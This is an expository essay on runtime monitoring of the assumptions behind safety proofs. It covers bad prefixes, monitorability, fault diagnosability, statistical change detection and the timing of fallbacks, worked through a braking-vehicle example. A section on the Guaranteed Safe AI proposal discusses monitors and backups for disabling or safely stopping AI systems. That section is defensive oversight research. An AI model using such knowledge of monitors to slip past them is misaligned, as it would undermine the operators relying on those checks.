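# Detecting a violated assumption in time to act on it

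## Why a violation can be detectable and still be detected too late

A mathematical proof of a machine's safety shows that the machine will never do a particular harmful thing as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings, sensors and physics hold. Nobody can confirm before the machine is put to work that these assumptions will always hold. Designers therefore use runtime monitoring, in which a program checks for violated assumptions while the machine operates, and a violation triggers a simple emergency response. Even when the program is certain to detect a violation, it may do so too late for any response to help.

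A hypothetical vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), sees 50 m ahead and can brake at 5 m/s². Its brakes take effect 0.6 s after an alarm. Its designers have proved that it never collides, assuming that no stationary object stands in its lane, and braking is the only emergency response they have given it. If a pallet lies in the lane, a single sighting proves the assumption false. But the vehicle can see the pallet only within 50 m, and whether it can stop in that distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the 0.6 s delay. The violation is easy to detect, but detecting it does not help if the sighting comes after the last point at which braking can prevent a collision.

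### The terms, on the example

An *assumption* is something that a safety proof takes to be true about the environment, the sensors or the dynamics (here, "no stationary object stands in the lane"). The *safety requirement* is the condition that the machine must never break (here, "no collision"). If the vehicle stops short of a pallet in its lane, the assumption is false but the requirement still holds.

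A *trace* is the ordered record of events or states observed so far. The vehicle's trace might be "clear, clear, clear, object", with one entry per camera frame. A *bad prefix* is a finite trace that no continuation can make consistent with a given property. These four entries are a bad prefix for the vehicle's assumption, because an object has been in the lane and no later frame can change that. Adding ten more frames gives another bad prefix. The shortest one, which ends at "object", is the *minimal bad prefix*.

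An assumption is *refutable* if every violation of it shows up in some finite trace. "No stationary object in the lane" is refutable, provided the camera picks up what lies in front of it. "Every object in the lane eventually moves away" is not, because however long a pallet has lain there, someone may still collect it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives the usual formal definition. Let L be the set of infinite sequences of events that satisfy the property. The property is refutable if every infinite sequence w outside L has a finite beginning u such that uv lies outside L for every continuation v. Computer scientists call such a property a "safety property", even if it has nothing to do with harm, as in "No blue car ever appears".

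A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace and reports "violated", "satisfied" or "not yet known". The vehicle's monitor reports "not yet known" throughout an ordinary drive, because a clear lane so far doesn't rule out an obstacle round the next bend. Bollig proves that a definite verdict never changes, so the assumption about the whole drive stays violated even if somebody drags the pallet away. None of the verdicts indicates how fast the vehicle is going or how far away the pallet is.

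A *fallback* is the simple, separately verified response that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle's fallback is full braking, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous while a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback satisfies the safety requirement, provided its own assumptions hold, such as a dry road. The vehicle's state is roughly its speed and its distance to the pallet. The region includes low speeds far from the pallet but not high speeds close to it.

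An *irrecoverable action* is one after which no available fallback can satisfy the safety requirement. It can be as ordinary as the vehicle holding 20 m/s for an instant past the last point where braking would have been enough. Whether an action is irrecoverable depends on which fallbacks are available, since a vehicle that could also swerve might still meet the requirement from there.

### What a refuted assumption takes away

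Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write the kind of theorem at issue as

A → [α\*] S

Here α is one round of the model, in which the controller chooses an action and the physical system then evolves for a while. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that every run of the model from a state satisfying the assumptions A ends in a state satisfying the safety condition S. Some assumptions are stated explicitly in A, and others are built into the model α. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, two aircraft must not meet. A fixes their speeds and requires that they start apart, while α includes the assumption that the intruding aircraft flies in a straight line. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an intruder that turns or one that flies at the wrong speed.

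If the monitor reports that assumption A has failed, we can't conclude anything about S from the proof that A implies S. Mitsch and Platzer likewise conclude that when the observed behaviour departs from the model, the proof no longer rules out a collision, although nobody has been harmed yet.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, make the bookkeeping explicit for software components. A component comes with a contract A ⇒ G: if the environment behaves as A describes, the component delivers G. Adding a monitor turns the contract into

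(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ Alarm)

In the second case, the customer gets an alarm instead of G. To recover anything like G, somebody has to show what happens after the alarm.

Sokolsky and colleagues' small test case also shows that a broken assumption does not always lead to a wrong result. The program adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS points, each on its own line with a time, a latitude and a longitude. If a new sensor appends the altitude to every line, the input breaks the format assumption, but one of the two versions they examine ignores the extra number and still returns correct distances. If the sensor instead leaves out the line breaks, the same version reads only the first point and returns a wrong distance. Its monitor raises no alarm because it receives the data only after the input routine has processed them.

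Whether there is still time to act on a violation depends on the state of the system when the monitor detects it. If the vehicle is crawling through a car park when the pallet appears, it can easily stop. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the trace ends in the same entry and the monitor gives the same verdict, but it may be too late to do anything.

### The timing condition in words

The *detection delay* is the time from the violation to the alarm. The *response latency*, 0.6 s for the vehicle, is the time from the alarm until the fallback takes effect. A designer needs the sum of the two to be shorter than the time from the violation to the loss of recoverability. If it is, the system is still in the recoverable region when the fallback takes effect, and the detection is *timely*.

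Both sides of the comparison are measured from the violation, so the exact time assigned to it doesn't matter. If the pallet has been lying there for an hour before the vehicle comes along, that hour is added to both sides and cancels out. The comparison is then between the moment the brakes take effect and the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision.

Refutability guarantees only that the detection delay is finite, and a finite delay can be arbitrarily long. Bollig gives an example from the related problem of diagnosing hidden faults. A system emits the signal p at every step. After a fault, which the observer cannot see, the system continues to emit p for some finite number of steps and then switches permanently to r. Every fault is therefore eventually detectable, but for any deadline of D steps, there is a run in which the observer still cannot tell, D steps after the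 fault, that it has occurred. A fixed bound on the delay would be enough only if it were shorter than the time available to act.

A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 is an example of late detection. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, an accident brief by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the timings from the car's own data. A Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on was following another vehicle at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes to get round a fire truck standing diagonally across the lane. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its preset speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 s before impact and sounded a warning, and the car hit the truck at 30.9 mph.

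At that speed a car covers less than 7 m in 0.49 s. Braking at 5 m/s², it would need well over twice that distance to stop. If the detector had found the object three seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 21 mph with more than 30 m to go, there would have been ample room to stop. It did find the object, but too late to make a difference. Nobody had proved this car safe, and its manual required the driver to be ready to brake at all times, so the crash doesn't show whether safety proofs work.

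*RESCUE* (2026) measured alarm timing more systematically, in robots. It tested monitors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It compared the time of each alarm with a "recoverability horizon", the point after which intervention no longer rescues the attempt. In one test condition, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the attempts for which both times exist. The horizon often closes early in these attempts, however, so the paper cautions that a late alarm does not by itself establish poor timing. All 262 failures were also of one mild kind, in which the robot ran out of its 220 steps. The result therefore suggests how late alarms can come, but it does not estimate how often a late alarm leads to harm.

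A monitor can also use up the time left to act. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the same class of robot models, warns that the time spent computing a diagnosis may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during every tenth of a second of analysis.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) states the condition as a theorem. A controller relies on a safety certificate that remains valid for a known time Φ. It checks Φ every Δt seconds and needs at most L seconds to produce a new certificate. If Φ > L + Δt when that work begins, more than Δt of certified time remains when it ends. If a check finds Φ ≤ Δt, the fallback starts at once. The theorem explicitly assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, so applying it to the vehicle would mean ignoring the 0.6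 s, which is a good part of the problem.

### Why the question arises for AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems the kind of assurance that engineers demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. In its proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is therefore conditional, like the vehicle's, but it depends on a far larger assumption, that the world model is accurate. That model may have to cover human behaviour, and for complex surroundings a machine may have to learn it from data.

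Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and write that the relevant parts of the model should therefore be open to audit or run-time monitoring. In deployment, a monitor would look for signs that the model is inaccurate, and operators could then have the AI system disabled. Where switching it off would be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, they call for a trustworthy backup system that brings the whole system to a safe state. In their sketch of an autonomous vehicle, run-time monitors check whether the assumptions about the vehicle's intended operating conditions still hold. If they don't, the vehicle is "to predictively take backup action". The backup, which may have several levels, has to meet a less demanding specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

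The proposal calls for a "rapid" automatic response, and its use of "predictively" suggests an awareness of the timing problem. But it attaches no condition to either word that would let a designer determine whether a given monitor is quick enough for a given backup, and it doesn't specify the states from which the backup must be able to reach safety. It does suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This limits how long the system can run on an outdated model, but doesn't help it respond in time to a pallet 50 m away.

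The proposal's formal definition has the same gap. It lists a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions), a world model, a specification and a verifier, but no monitor or backup. The guarantee is a value that the verifier computes from the policy and the model. The monitor and backup could be made part of the policy, since it may depend on everything observed so far. But the verifier would then need a second, wider world model in which the first one fails, and the timing condition would have to be proved within that model. A position paper can reasonably leave that work to others, but someone judging a safety claim built on the proposal can't. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) at least states that, for machines that act in the physical world, runtime protection has to respond "before intervention becomes infeasible" and that detection alone does not prevent harm.

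### Suspending a program, stopping a car

Mitsch and Platzer begin their paper by contrasting pure software with systems that have a physical part. In pure software, they write, it may be enough to monitor the critical property itself. When the property fails, the monitor suspends the program and raises an exception, and the program can wait while the surrounding code deals with the problem. They call the same approach fundamentally flawed for a system with a physical part, "because there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". For example, if a car is moving at 20 m/s when its controller is suspended, it keeps moving.

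Suppose a car must stay at least one foot away from other cars. A monitor that checks only this requirement raises its alarm when the gap is already less than a foot, and by then a collision may be inevitable. Mitsch and Platzer derive a stricter check from the safety proof, which compares the gap with the distance the car needs to stop at its current speed. This check raises the alarm while there is still room to brake. They also prove that a fallback can then keep the system safe, provided the model and the timing of the intervention meet certain conditions.

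Whether a violation can still be corrected once it is detected doesn't depend only on whether the system is software or machinery. Mitsch and Platzer count a bad steering command as recoverable if it has not yet reached the wheels, because the fallback can replace it before it has any physical effect. But suspending a program a second after it has sent a payment order does little good.

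## Finding the earliest moment at which observation refutes the assumption

To tell whether an alarm comes in time, a designer must know the earliest moment at which the recorded events could justify one. They find it by writing the assumption as a property of traces and working out its minimal bad prefixes.

The usual language for this is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, F φ means that it holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that it holds at the next step. The vehicle's assumption becomes

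G (not object)

and its minimal bad prefixes are "object", "clear, object", "clear, clear, object" and so on.

The earliest moment of refutation depends on what the trace records. So far the entry "object" has meant a stationary object, as if the camera software could recognise one from a single frame. If each entry records only a distance, a reading of 50 m could come from a pallet or a slow lorry. A second exact reading a tenth of a second later distinguishes them, because the vehicle has moved 2 m and the distance to a pallet has shrunk by the same amount. The minimal bad prefix is now one entry longer, and the vehicle is 2 m closer to the pallet when it ends.

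### The earliest justified verdict

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave the three verdicts of a monitor their standard definition. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, restate it. For a formula φ and a finite trace t, the verdict is

- "satisfied" if tu satisfies φ for every infinite continuation u,
- "violated" if tu violates φ for every infinite continuation u,
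- "not yet known" otherwise.

The verdict therefore turns to "violated" exactly at the minimal bad prefix. One entry earlier, some continuation would still have satisfied the assumption, so a monitor that goes by the trace alone can't report sooner without risking a false alarm. (A monitor with a model of the system sometimes can, because the model rules some continuations out.)

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) summarises how to build such a monitor from a formula. The first step translates the formula into an automaton that reads infinite traces. The second finds the automaton's states from which at least one continuation satisfies the formula. A finite trace that leads to none of these states is a bad prefix. Repeating both steps on the negated formula identifies the traces that can still violate the original. The monitor runs both automata side by side. It reports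 "violated" when the trace leads to none of the states found in the first automaton, and "satisfied" when it leads to none of those found in the second. For the vehicle, the trace leads to such a state in the first automaton as long as the entries read "clear", and to none after "object".

### What monitorability leaves open

A property is *monitorable*, in the standard sense that Bollig also uses, if every finite trace has some extension with a conclusive verdict, so further observation could always still produce one. In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) call this strong monitorability, and call a property weakly monitorable if at least one finite trace leads to a conclusive verdict.

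Even the strong version of monitorability does not guarantee that an alarm is possible, because the only conclusive verdict may be "satisfied". For example, the assumption "the remote operator eventually replies", or F reply, is monitorable because any trace can continue with a reply, which satisfies the assumption for good. But no finite trace can refute it, just as none can refute "every object in the lane eventually moves away", so an operator who never replies never triggers an alarm.

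*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) sorts the competing definitions of monitorability by what each guarantees about the monitor. One of its examples is the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". A monitor for this property can always still reach a verdict, because a failure could occur at any time and would prove the property violated. But a run with neither failure nor success also violates the property, and the monitor raises no alarm. A safety designer needs the guarantee that Aceto and colleagues call violation-completeness, which means that the monitor rejects every trace that violates the property. On infinite traces, this is equivalent to refutability.

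The definition also sets no limit on the length of the extension. Suppose a depot logs departures and returns, and the assumption is that the depot never has all its vehicles back once the first has left. After n departures and no returns, the shortest extension that refutes this consists of n returns. If the fleet can grow without limit, no fixed number of steps is enough for every case.

The situation is a little better for formulas of linear temporal logic, because their monitors are finite machines. If a monitor has N states and can still reach a conclusive one, some extension of fewer than N steps leads there. But the system may not take that extension. In one of Bollig's examples, a system may idle for any number of steps before it shows either r, which reveals that an error has occurred, or s, which reveals that none ever will. The next step could always bring the verdict, but the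 system may idle past any deadline.

### Monitors that report late

Even where the minimal bad prefix comes early, a particular monitor may miss it and report only on a longer one. Consider the assumption "after a, the next state has p and the next state has not-p", or

G (a → (X p and X not-p))

The formula makes two claims about the state after a, and no state can satisfy both, so it is equivalent to saying that a never happens. The single event a is therefore already a minimal bad prefix. However, a monitor that checks the formula step by step reads a, records the two claims, and finds one of them false only when it reads the next state, so it reports the violation one event late.

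Computer scientists call a bad prefix *informative* if its events are enough to falsify the formula piece by piece, without reasoning about what could come next. Here "a" is a bad prefix, but it becomes informative only after one more event, whatever that event is. At ten events per second, the vehicle travels another 2 m before that event arrives.

A monitor can remove this lag by simplifying what it still has to check. After a, the remaining claim is "p and not-p", which ordinary logic reduces to "false". If the assumption concerns the state after next, though, the remaining claim is "X p and X not-p". Simple rules treat its two parts as unrelated, so the monitor is again one event late. Amjad and colleagues give the opposite example of "X a or X not-a", which is always true, although a monitor with simple rules detects this only after reading one state. They prove that step-by-step checking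 agrees with the three-valued definition as long as the monitor detects every formula that has become trivially true or trivially false. It can do this by translating the formula and its negation into automata at each step and testing whether either accepts anything, but this is slow.

The lag can also be much longer than one event. If the assumption is instead "after a, p eventually holds and p never holds", the event a again refutes it immediately. But a monitor that tracks the two claims separately reports a violation only when p occurs. If p never occurs, it reports "not yet known" forever.

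People accept monitors that lag mainly because they can be much smaller. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) study how to check safety properties on a design before anyone runs it. They call an automaton *tight* if it recognises all the bad prefixes of a property. A tight automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For checking a design in advance, a smaller automaton is enough if it recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating run, because any counterexample proves the design wrong. But a monitor's delay depends on which bad prefix the automaton recognises, so a safety claim that cites a tool built for checking designs in advance needs a separate argument about lag.

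Nobody would write the assumption in this example on purpose, but the same problem can arise by accident. A safety proof may rest on dozens of assumptions by different people, and two of them can make incompatible demands after some rare event. If each assumption has its own monitor, both monitors report "not yet known" even though no continuation can satisfy both assumptions. No rule for combining the verdicts can fix this in general, because the verdicts on the parts do not determine the verdict on the whole. Amjad and colleagues show this with "F a or F not-a", which is satisfied before anything happens, and "F b or F not-c", which isn't, although all four parts have the verdict "not yet known". A single monitor for the conjunction of all the assumptions avoids the problem but requires a larger automaton.

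### Violations that the sensors do not record

So far the trace has included every relevant event, but often the violation itself is missing and the monitor has to infer it from later effects. Bollig compares four small systems in which an observer can see the signals p and r but not the fault e. If no fault occurs, all four emit p forever.

| System | What the observer sees once the fault occurs | Steps until the observer can be certain |
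|---|---|---|
| S3 | a blank at the moment of the fault, then p forever | 0 |
| S1 | p at the moment of the fault, p once more, then r forever | 2 |
| S4 | p at the moment of the fault, p for any finite number of further steps, then r forever | finite, with no bound |
| S2 | p forever | never |

Suppose the fault occurs at step 3. In S1 the observer sees p at steps 1 to 4 and r from step 5. At step 4 the observer can't yet be certain that a fault has occurred, because a fault-free system also emits four p's in a row. No fault-free run contains r, so the observer can be certain at step 5. The delay is two steps no matter when the fault occurs.

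In S4, the earlier example, every fault is eventually detected, but there is no fixed limit on how many steps detection takes. Only S1 gives a designer a number to use in a timing calculation.

Bollig's formal definition uses a precise notion of knowledge, in which an observer knows a statement if it is true in every run of the system that matches the observations so far. A system is *diagnosable* with delay D if

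G (e → X^D K P e)

Here X^D means "D steps later", K means "the observer knows" and P means "at some point up to now". In words, D steps after any fault, the observer knows that a fault has occurred. S1 satisfies this with D = 2. The unbounded form replaces X^D with F, so the observer must know at some later step, with no limit on when. S4 satisfies only the unbounded form. The word "diagnosable" on its own is ambiguous. In Bollig's notes, S4 is diagnosable according to the introduction but not according to the later definition. A safety claim that uses the word should therefore give the value of D.

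D steps are too few exactly when the system has two runs that look the same to the observer up to D steps after a fault in one of them, while the other has had no fault by then. S1 has such a pair for D = 1, where both runs show only p's, but not for D = 2, because the faulty run shows r. S4 has such a pair for every D. An algorithm can search a finite-state model for such a pair in time polynomial in the size of the model and in D.

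Bollig notes that in a finite-state system where every infinite path through the model counts as a possible run, eventual detection implies detection within a fixed bound. Detection in S4 is eventual but unbounded only because the model excludes the run in which the system emits p forever after a fault, without limiting how long the p's can last. A guarantee of eventual detection with no bound thus often rests on a further assumption that the effects of a fault will show up sooner or later. If that assumption fails, S4 behaves like S2 and the monitor never raises an alarm.

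D also determines what can be concluded from a monitor's silence. For a single observer, Bollig proves that detecting faults within D steps is equivalent to being able to confirm, at each step of a fault-free run from step D onwards, that no fault had occurred as of D steps earlier. With D = 2 and ten steps per second, silence means that no fault had occurred as of 0.2 s ago. The equivalence does not hold when several monitors each see only part of the system and do not share what they see. For each fault, there may be a monitor that can detect it, even though no monitor can ever confirm that there was no fault.

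Diagnosability does not restrict what the system does during the D steps. Safe diagnosability, a stronger property, also requires detection before the system can do something forbidden.

### Deadlines and silence

Counting steps is enough only if the steps come at regular intervals. Grosen and colleagues extend monitorability to properties with real-time constraints, such as "b occurs between 20 and 40 seconds after the start". They replace the verdict "not yet known" with two times, the least time before the verdict could be "satisfied" and the least time before it could be "violated". If the only event so far is an a at 5.1 s, "satisfied" is possible after another 14.9 s at the earliest, and "violated" after another 34.9 s.

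Both are lower bounds, so they can rule out a monitor but can't show that one is fast enough. If at least 34.9 s must pass before the trace can refute the assumption, and the system stops being recoverable after 10 s, no monitor that relies on this trace alone can detect the violation in time. If the system stays recoverable for 60 s, the lower bound alone doesn't show that a monitor would be in time, because the actual refutation might come much later than the bound. In this example it can't, but only because the assumption contains a deadline and is false once 40 s have passed without a b in the permitted interval.

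A deadline can make an assumption useful by making it refutable. Observation can never refute "every object in the lane eventually moves away", but it can refute "every object in the lane moves away within 30 s" 30 s after an object appears. A proof that needs only the first version still works with the second, since the second implies the first. However, the second version fails more often, for instance when somebody collects a pallet after 31 s.

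A monitor for deadlines needs its own clock. Suppose the vehicle's proof assumes that the camera delivers a frame at least every 0.2 s, and the camera fails. No further event arrives, so a monitor that runs only when it receives an event never runs again. Grosen and colleagues show that time alone can make a verdict conclusive, and how to compute the earliest moment at which checking again, with no new event, could change the verdict.

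What a tool can calculate here depends on how the designer specifies the property. An algorithm can decide monitorability and compute both times if the specification is a deterministic timed automaton, in which the current state, the clock readings and the next event together allow only one next state. For nondeterministic timed automata, Grosen and colleagues prove that monitorability is undecidable. Even then, an algorithm can decide whether some sequence of at most n further events would lead to the verdict "violated".

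### Assumptions that no single observation refutes

Suppose the vehicle carries two range sensors, and its proof assumes that the difference between their readings is Gaussian with mean zero. A Gaussian variable can take any value, so a large difference, or a long run of them, would be unlikely under the assumption but wouldn't contradict it. The assumption therefore has no bad prefix, and a three-valued monitor would report "not yet known" forever.

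The designer can still detect a violation by accepting some false alarms. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test. Let f₀ be the probability density of a reading while the assumption holds and f₁ the density after it has failed. For each new reading x, the monitor computes log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely under f₁ than under f₀ and negative if it is less likely. The monitor adds this value to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

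While the assumption holds, the total tends to fall back to zero. After a violation, it rises at each step by an average of

D(f₁‖f₀) = the mean of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over readings x from f₁

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change one reading supplies on average. (It has nothing to do with the number of steps D in the definition of diagnosability.) The total therefore needs about h/D(f₁‖f₀) readings to reach the threshold. The mean time between false alarms, T, is the average number of readings from one false alarm to the next while the assumption is true. It grows roughly as e^h, so the designer has to set h to about log T. Together these give

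average delay ≈ log T / D(f₁‖f₀)

A classical theorem of sequential statistics shows that, as false alarms become very rare, no other test with the same T has a shorter worst-case average delay, to leading order.

For Gaussian readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. Suppose the designer tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 samples, so that log T is about 9.2. A shift of half a standard deviation has a divergence of 0.125, and the formula gives a delay of about 74 samples, or 7.4 s at 10 Hz. At 20 m/s the vehicle covers almost 150 m in that time, about three times its sensing range. A shift of a full standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5, which reduces the delay to about 18 samples, or 1.8 s, in which the vehicle covers 37 m.

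One false alarm per 10,000 samples would mean one about every 17 minutes, which is far too many if each one triggers full braking. Fortunately, the delay grows only logarithmically with the time between false alarms. Reducing the rate to one per 1,000 hours of driving, or 36 million samples, makes false alarms 3,600 times rarer but slightly less than doubles the delay for the smaller shift, from 74 samples to about 139. The size of the shift matters more, since halving it quadruples the delay. Slow sensor drift is even harder to detect because the shift starts near zero.

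These figures are less certain than the two steps of S1. The formula gives only the leading term and somewhat overestimates the delay at this rate of false alarms. A finer approximation for the same test gives about 50 and 15 samples. The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent and the size of the shift is known. Sampling ten times as fast would cut 7.4 s to 0.74 s if the errors were independent, but successive errors of a real sensor are often similar, in which case the extra readings add little evidence. The result is also an average, and an unlucky sequence of readings can delay the alarm by any amount, so a designer can state the probability of detection by a given time but cannot guarantee detection by any fixed time.

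### Ranking assumptions by detection delay

The cases so far give five ranks.

| When observation refutes the assumption | Example | What a designer can promise about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "No stationary object in the visible part of the lane"; a fault in S3 | no delay beyond sensing and computing time |
| Within a bound | "A frame arrives at least every 0.2 s"; a fault in S1 | a fixed number of seconds or steps |
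| After a finite but unbounded time | a fault in S4 | that the wait will end |
| Only statistically | "The two range sensors agree on average" | an average, for a chosen rate of false alarms |
| Never | "Every object eventually moves away"; a fault in S2 | nothing |

The table ranks assumptions by the strength of the guarantee on detection time, so a violation of a lower-ranked assumption may still be detected sooner. A statistical test that needs 18 samples on average will usually finish before an S4 fault that stays hidden for an hour is detected. But only the first two ranks give the fixed time limit that a proof of timely detection needs. The statistical rank can support a claim about probabilities, while the unbounded rank supports neither without added information about how long the wait tends to be.

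The last rank includes all liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi note in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* that these properties have no bad prefixes, meaning that no finite trace can refute them. Aceto and colleagues give an example that no finite trace can confirm or refute, "r appears only a finite number of times". r might never appear again after any number of appearances, and it might return after any absence and keep appearing forever.

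Some assumptions start in a better rank and drop to the last one during operation. Ferrando and Cardoso discuss a property that is easy to confirm if the first event is of one type and impossible to decide if it is of another. After the second type of event, the monitor reports "not yet known" for the rest of the run, which is also what a working monitor normally reports. They propose monitors that detect this condition and stop, mainly to free memory and computing power on small machines such as an inspection rover. On a machine whose safety depends on the monitor, the same signal is more urgent, because it means that nothing is checking the assumption any more.

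An assumption's rank also depends on the sensors. "No stationary object in the lane" belongs in the first row only for the part of the lane that the camera covers. For the whole lane, it belongs in the third row at best, because a pallet 10 km ahead stays out of sight until the vehicle gets close, however long that takes. The wait itself is harmless, since a pallet that far away poses no danger. But the vehicle's earliest possible alarm comes at a fixed distance from the pallet, 50 m, rather than at a fixed time after the pallet fell.

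## Finding the last moment at which a fallback still works

A designer who knows when an alarm can come also needs to know how long the fallback stays useful. That depends on the machine's state and on what the fallback can do, whether or not a monitor has noticed anything. To separate this limit from delays in detection and braking, suppose for now that the vehicle recognises the pallet the instant it comes into view and brakes without the 0.6 s delay.

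A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The vehicle first detects the pallet from 50 m away, so it can drive on for 10 m before it has to brake.

### The recoverable region

A state is *admissible* if it doesn't itself break the safety requirement. For the vehicle, every state short of a collision is admissible, even 1 m from the pallet at 20 m/s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

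To show that the fallback works from every state in some set R, a designer proves two things:

- every state in R is admissible,
- if the fallback takes over in any state in R, the state never leaves R.

Suppose every state in a set meets the safety requirement, and the fallback keeps the system in that set once it starts there. If the fallback takes over while the system is in the set, the requirement holds for as long as the fallback stays in control. Control engineers call a set with the second property *forward invariant*.

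For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the pallet and let R contain the states with

d ≥ v²/10

These states are all admissible if stopping exactly at the pallet doesn't count as a collision. While the vehicle brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate 2v × 5/10 = v. The margin d − v²/10 therefore stays constant until the vehicle stops, so the vehicle never leaves R. If it starts to brake with a margin of 3 m, it stops 3 m short of the pallet.

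The inequality also gives a maximum speed of √(10d) for each distance d, which is 22.4 m/s at 50 m, 14.1 m/s at 20 m and 10 m/s at 10 m. These speeds hold only for full braking. With the same vehicle and pallet, a gentler fallback that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s.

The relevant state can be battery charge rather than distance and speed. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies a small rover that must never run out of power. Its fallback is to drive back to the last power station it visited, and its navigation component guarantees that the return trip takes no more energy than the trip out. A rover that left the station with a full battery therefore has to turn round while at least half the charge remains.

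### States from which nothing works

Another manoeuvre may still work when braking would fail. Suppose the vehicle can also swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², and must move 2 m sideways to clear the pallet. This takes about 0.9 s, during which the vehicle travels 18 m at 20 m/s. A vehicle 30 m from the pallet is outside the recoverable region of braking, but it can still avoid a collision by swerving if the neighbouring lane is free.

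The *viability kernel* is the set of all admissible states from which some control strategy can satisfy the requirement forever. It contains the recoverable region of every fallback. If the vehicle can only brake in a straight line, the kernel equals the recoverable region of full braking, because no strategy stops the vehicle in less distance. The kernel is larger if the vehicle can also steer.

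Hobbs and colleagues consider a craft that moves at constant speed near a wall and whose only fallback is to circle left. If it is heading straight for the wall, it must start the circle at least one turning radius away. If it is moving parallel to the wall with the wall on its left, it needs two turning radii, because the circle first carries it towards the wall. A craft that could also turn right would need no extra room in that position.

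Every strategy fails outside the kernel. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, defines these as states from which the system eventually collides with something, whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for the motion of the obstacles as well as the system, so a stationary robot can be in an inevitable collision state if a lorry is heading towards it and it can't get out of the way.

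*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook by Steven LaValle, shows that this region grows with the square of the speed. For a machine with no momentum, which can stop instantly, the region is just the obstacles. LaValle also considers a car that can't reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It is trapped, but it isn't in an inevitable collision state, because it can stop and stay there.

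A safety claim normally has to rest on the recoverable region of a particular fallback. Being in the kernel means that some strategy would work, but the machine also needs a verified program that carries it out. Designers can cover more of the kernel by verifying several fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues mention an aircraft system that considers nine manoeuvres for avoiding mid-air collisions. Such a system can wait until the last manoeuvre that still works is about to stop working.

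### Three moments for an alarm

Suppose the vehicle has a monitor for the safety requirement itself, "no collision". The monitor could raise an alarm at contact. If it also has a model of the vehicle's braking, it could raise the alarm at 39 m, where the model shows that a collision is unavoidable. The vehicle could instead start braking at 40 m, the last point at which braking can still prevent a collision.

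| Braking starts | Verdict on "no collision" | Speed at which the vehicle hits the pallet |
|---|---|---|
| at 40 m | not yet known | it stops at the pallet |
| at 39 m | violated, given the model | 3.2 m/s |
| at contact | violated, from the trace alone | 20 m/s |

With the model, the verdict comes 39 m earlier, almost two seconds of driving at 20 m/s, but still too late for the fallback to work. A better model or a faster computer can't change this, because a verdict of "violated" means that every continuation the model allows breaks the requirement, including the one in which the fallback takes over immediately. This holds for any requirement and any fallback, as long as the model includes the fallback among the possible continuations.

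The switch to the fallback therefore has to happen while the monitor's verdict is still "not yet known". At 40 m, the vehicle will avoid a collision if it brakes fully now and will collide if it holds its speed for another instant, so that verdict is correct. But the monitor gave the same verdict an hour earlier on an empty road, so the designer also needs the recoverable region to determine when to switch.

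A "violated" verdict can still come in time in two cases. In the first, the monitor uses a model in which nobody intervenes, and reports at 50 m that the vehicle will hit the pallet if it carries on as it is. This predicts only what happens under the current controller, so the fallback can still prevent the collision. In the second, the monitor checks the assumption instead of the requirement. "No stationary object stands in the lane" is conclusively violated at 50 m, while "no collision" is still open and the vehicle can stop with 10 m to spare. At 25 m/s, though, the stopping distance is 62.5 m, so the same verdict on the assumption comes too late.

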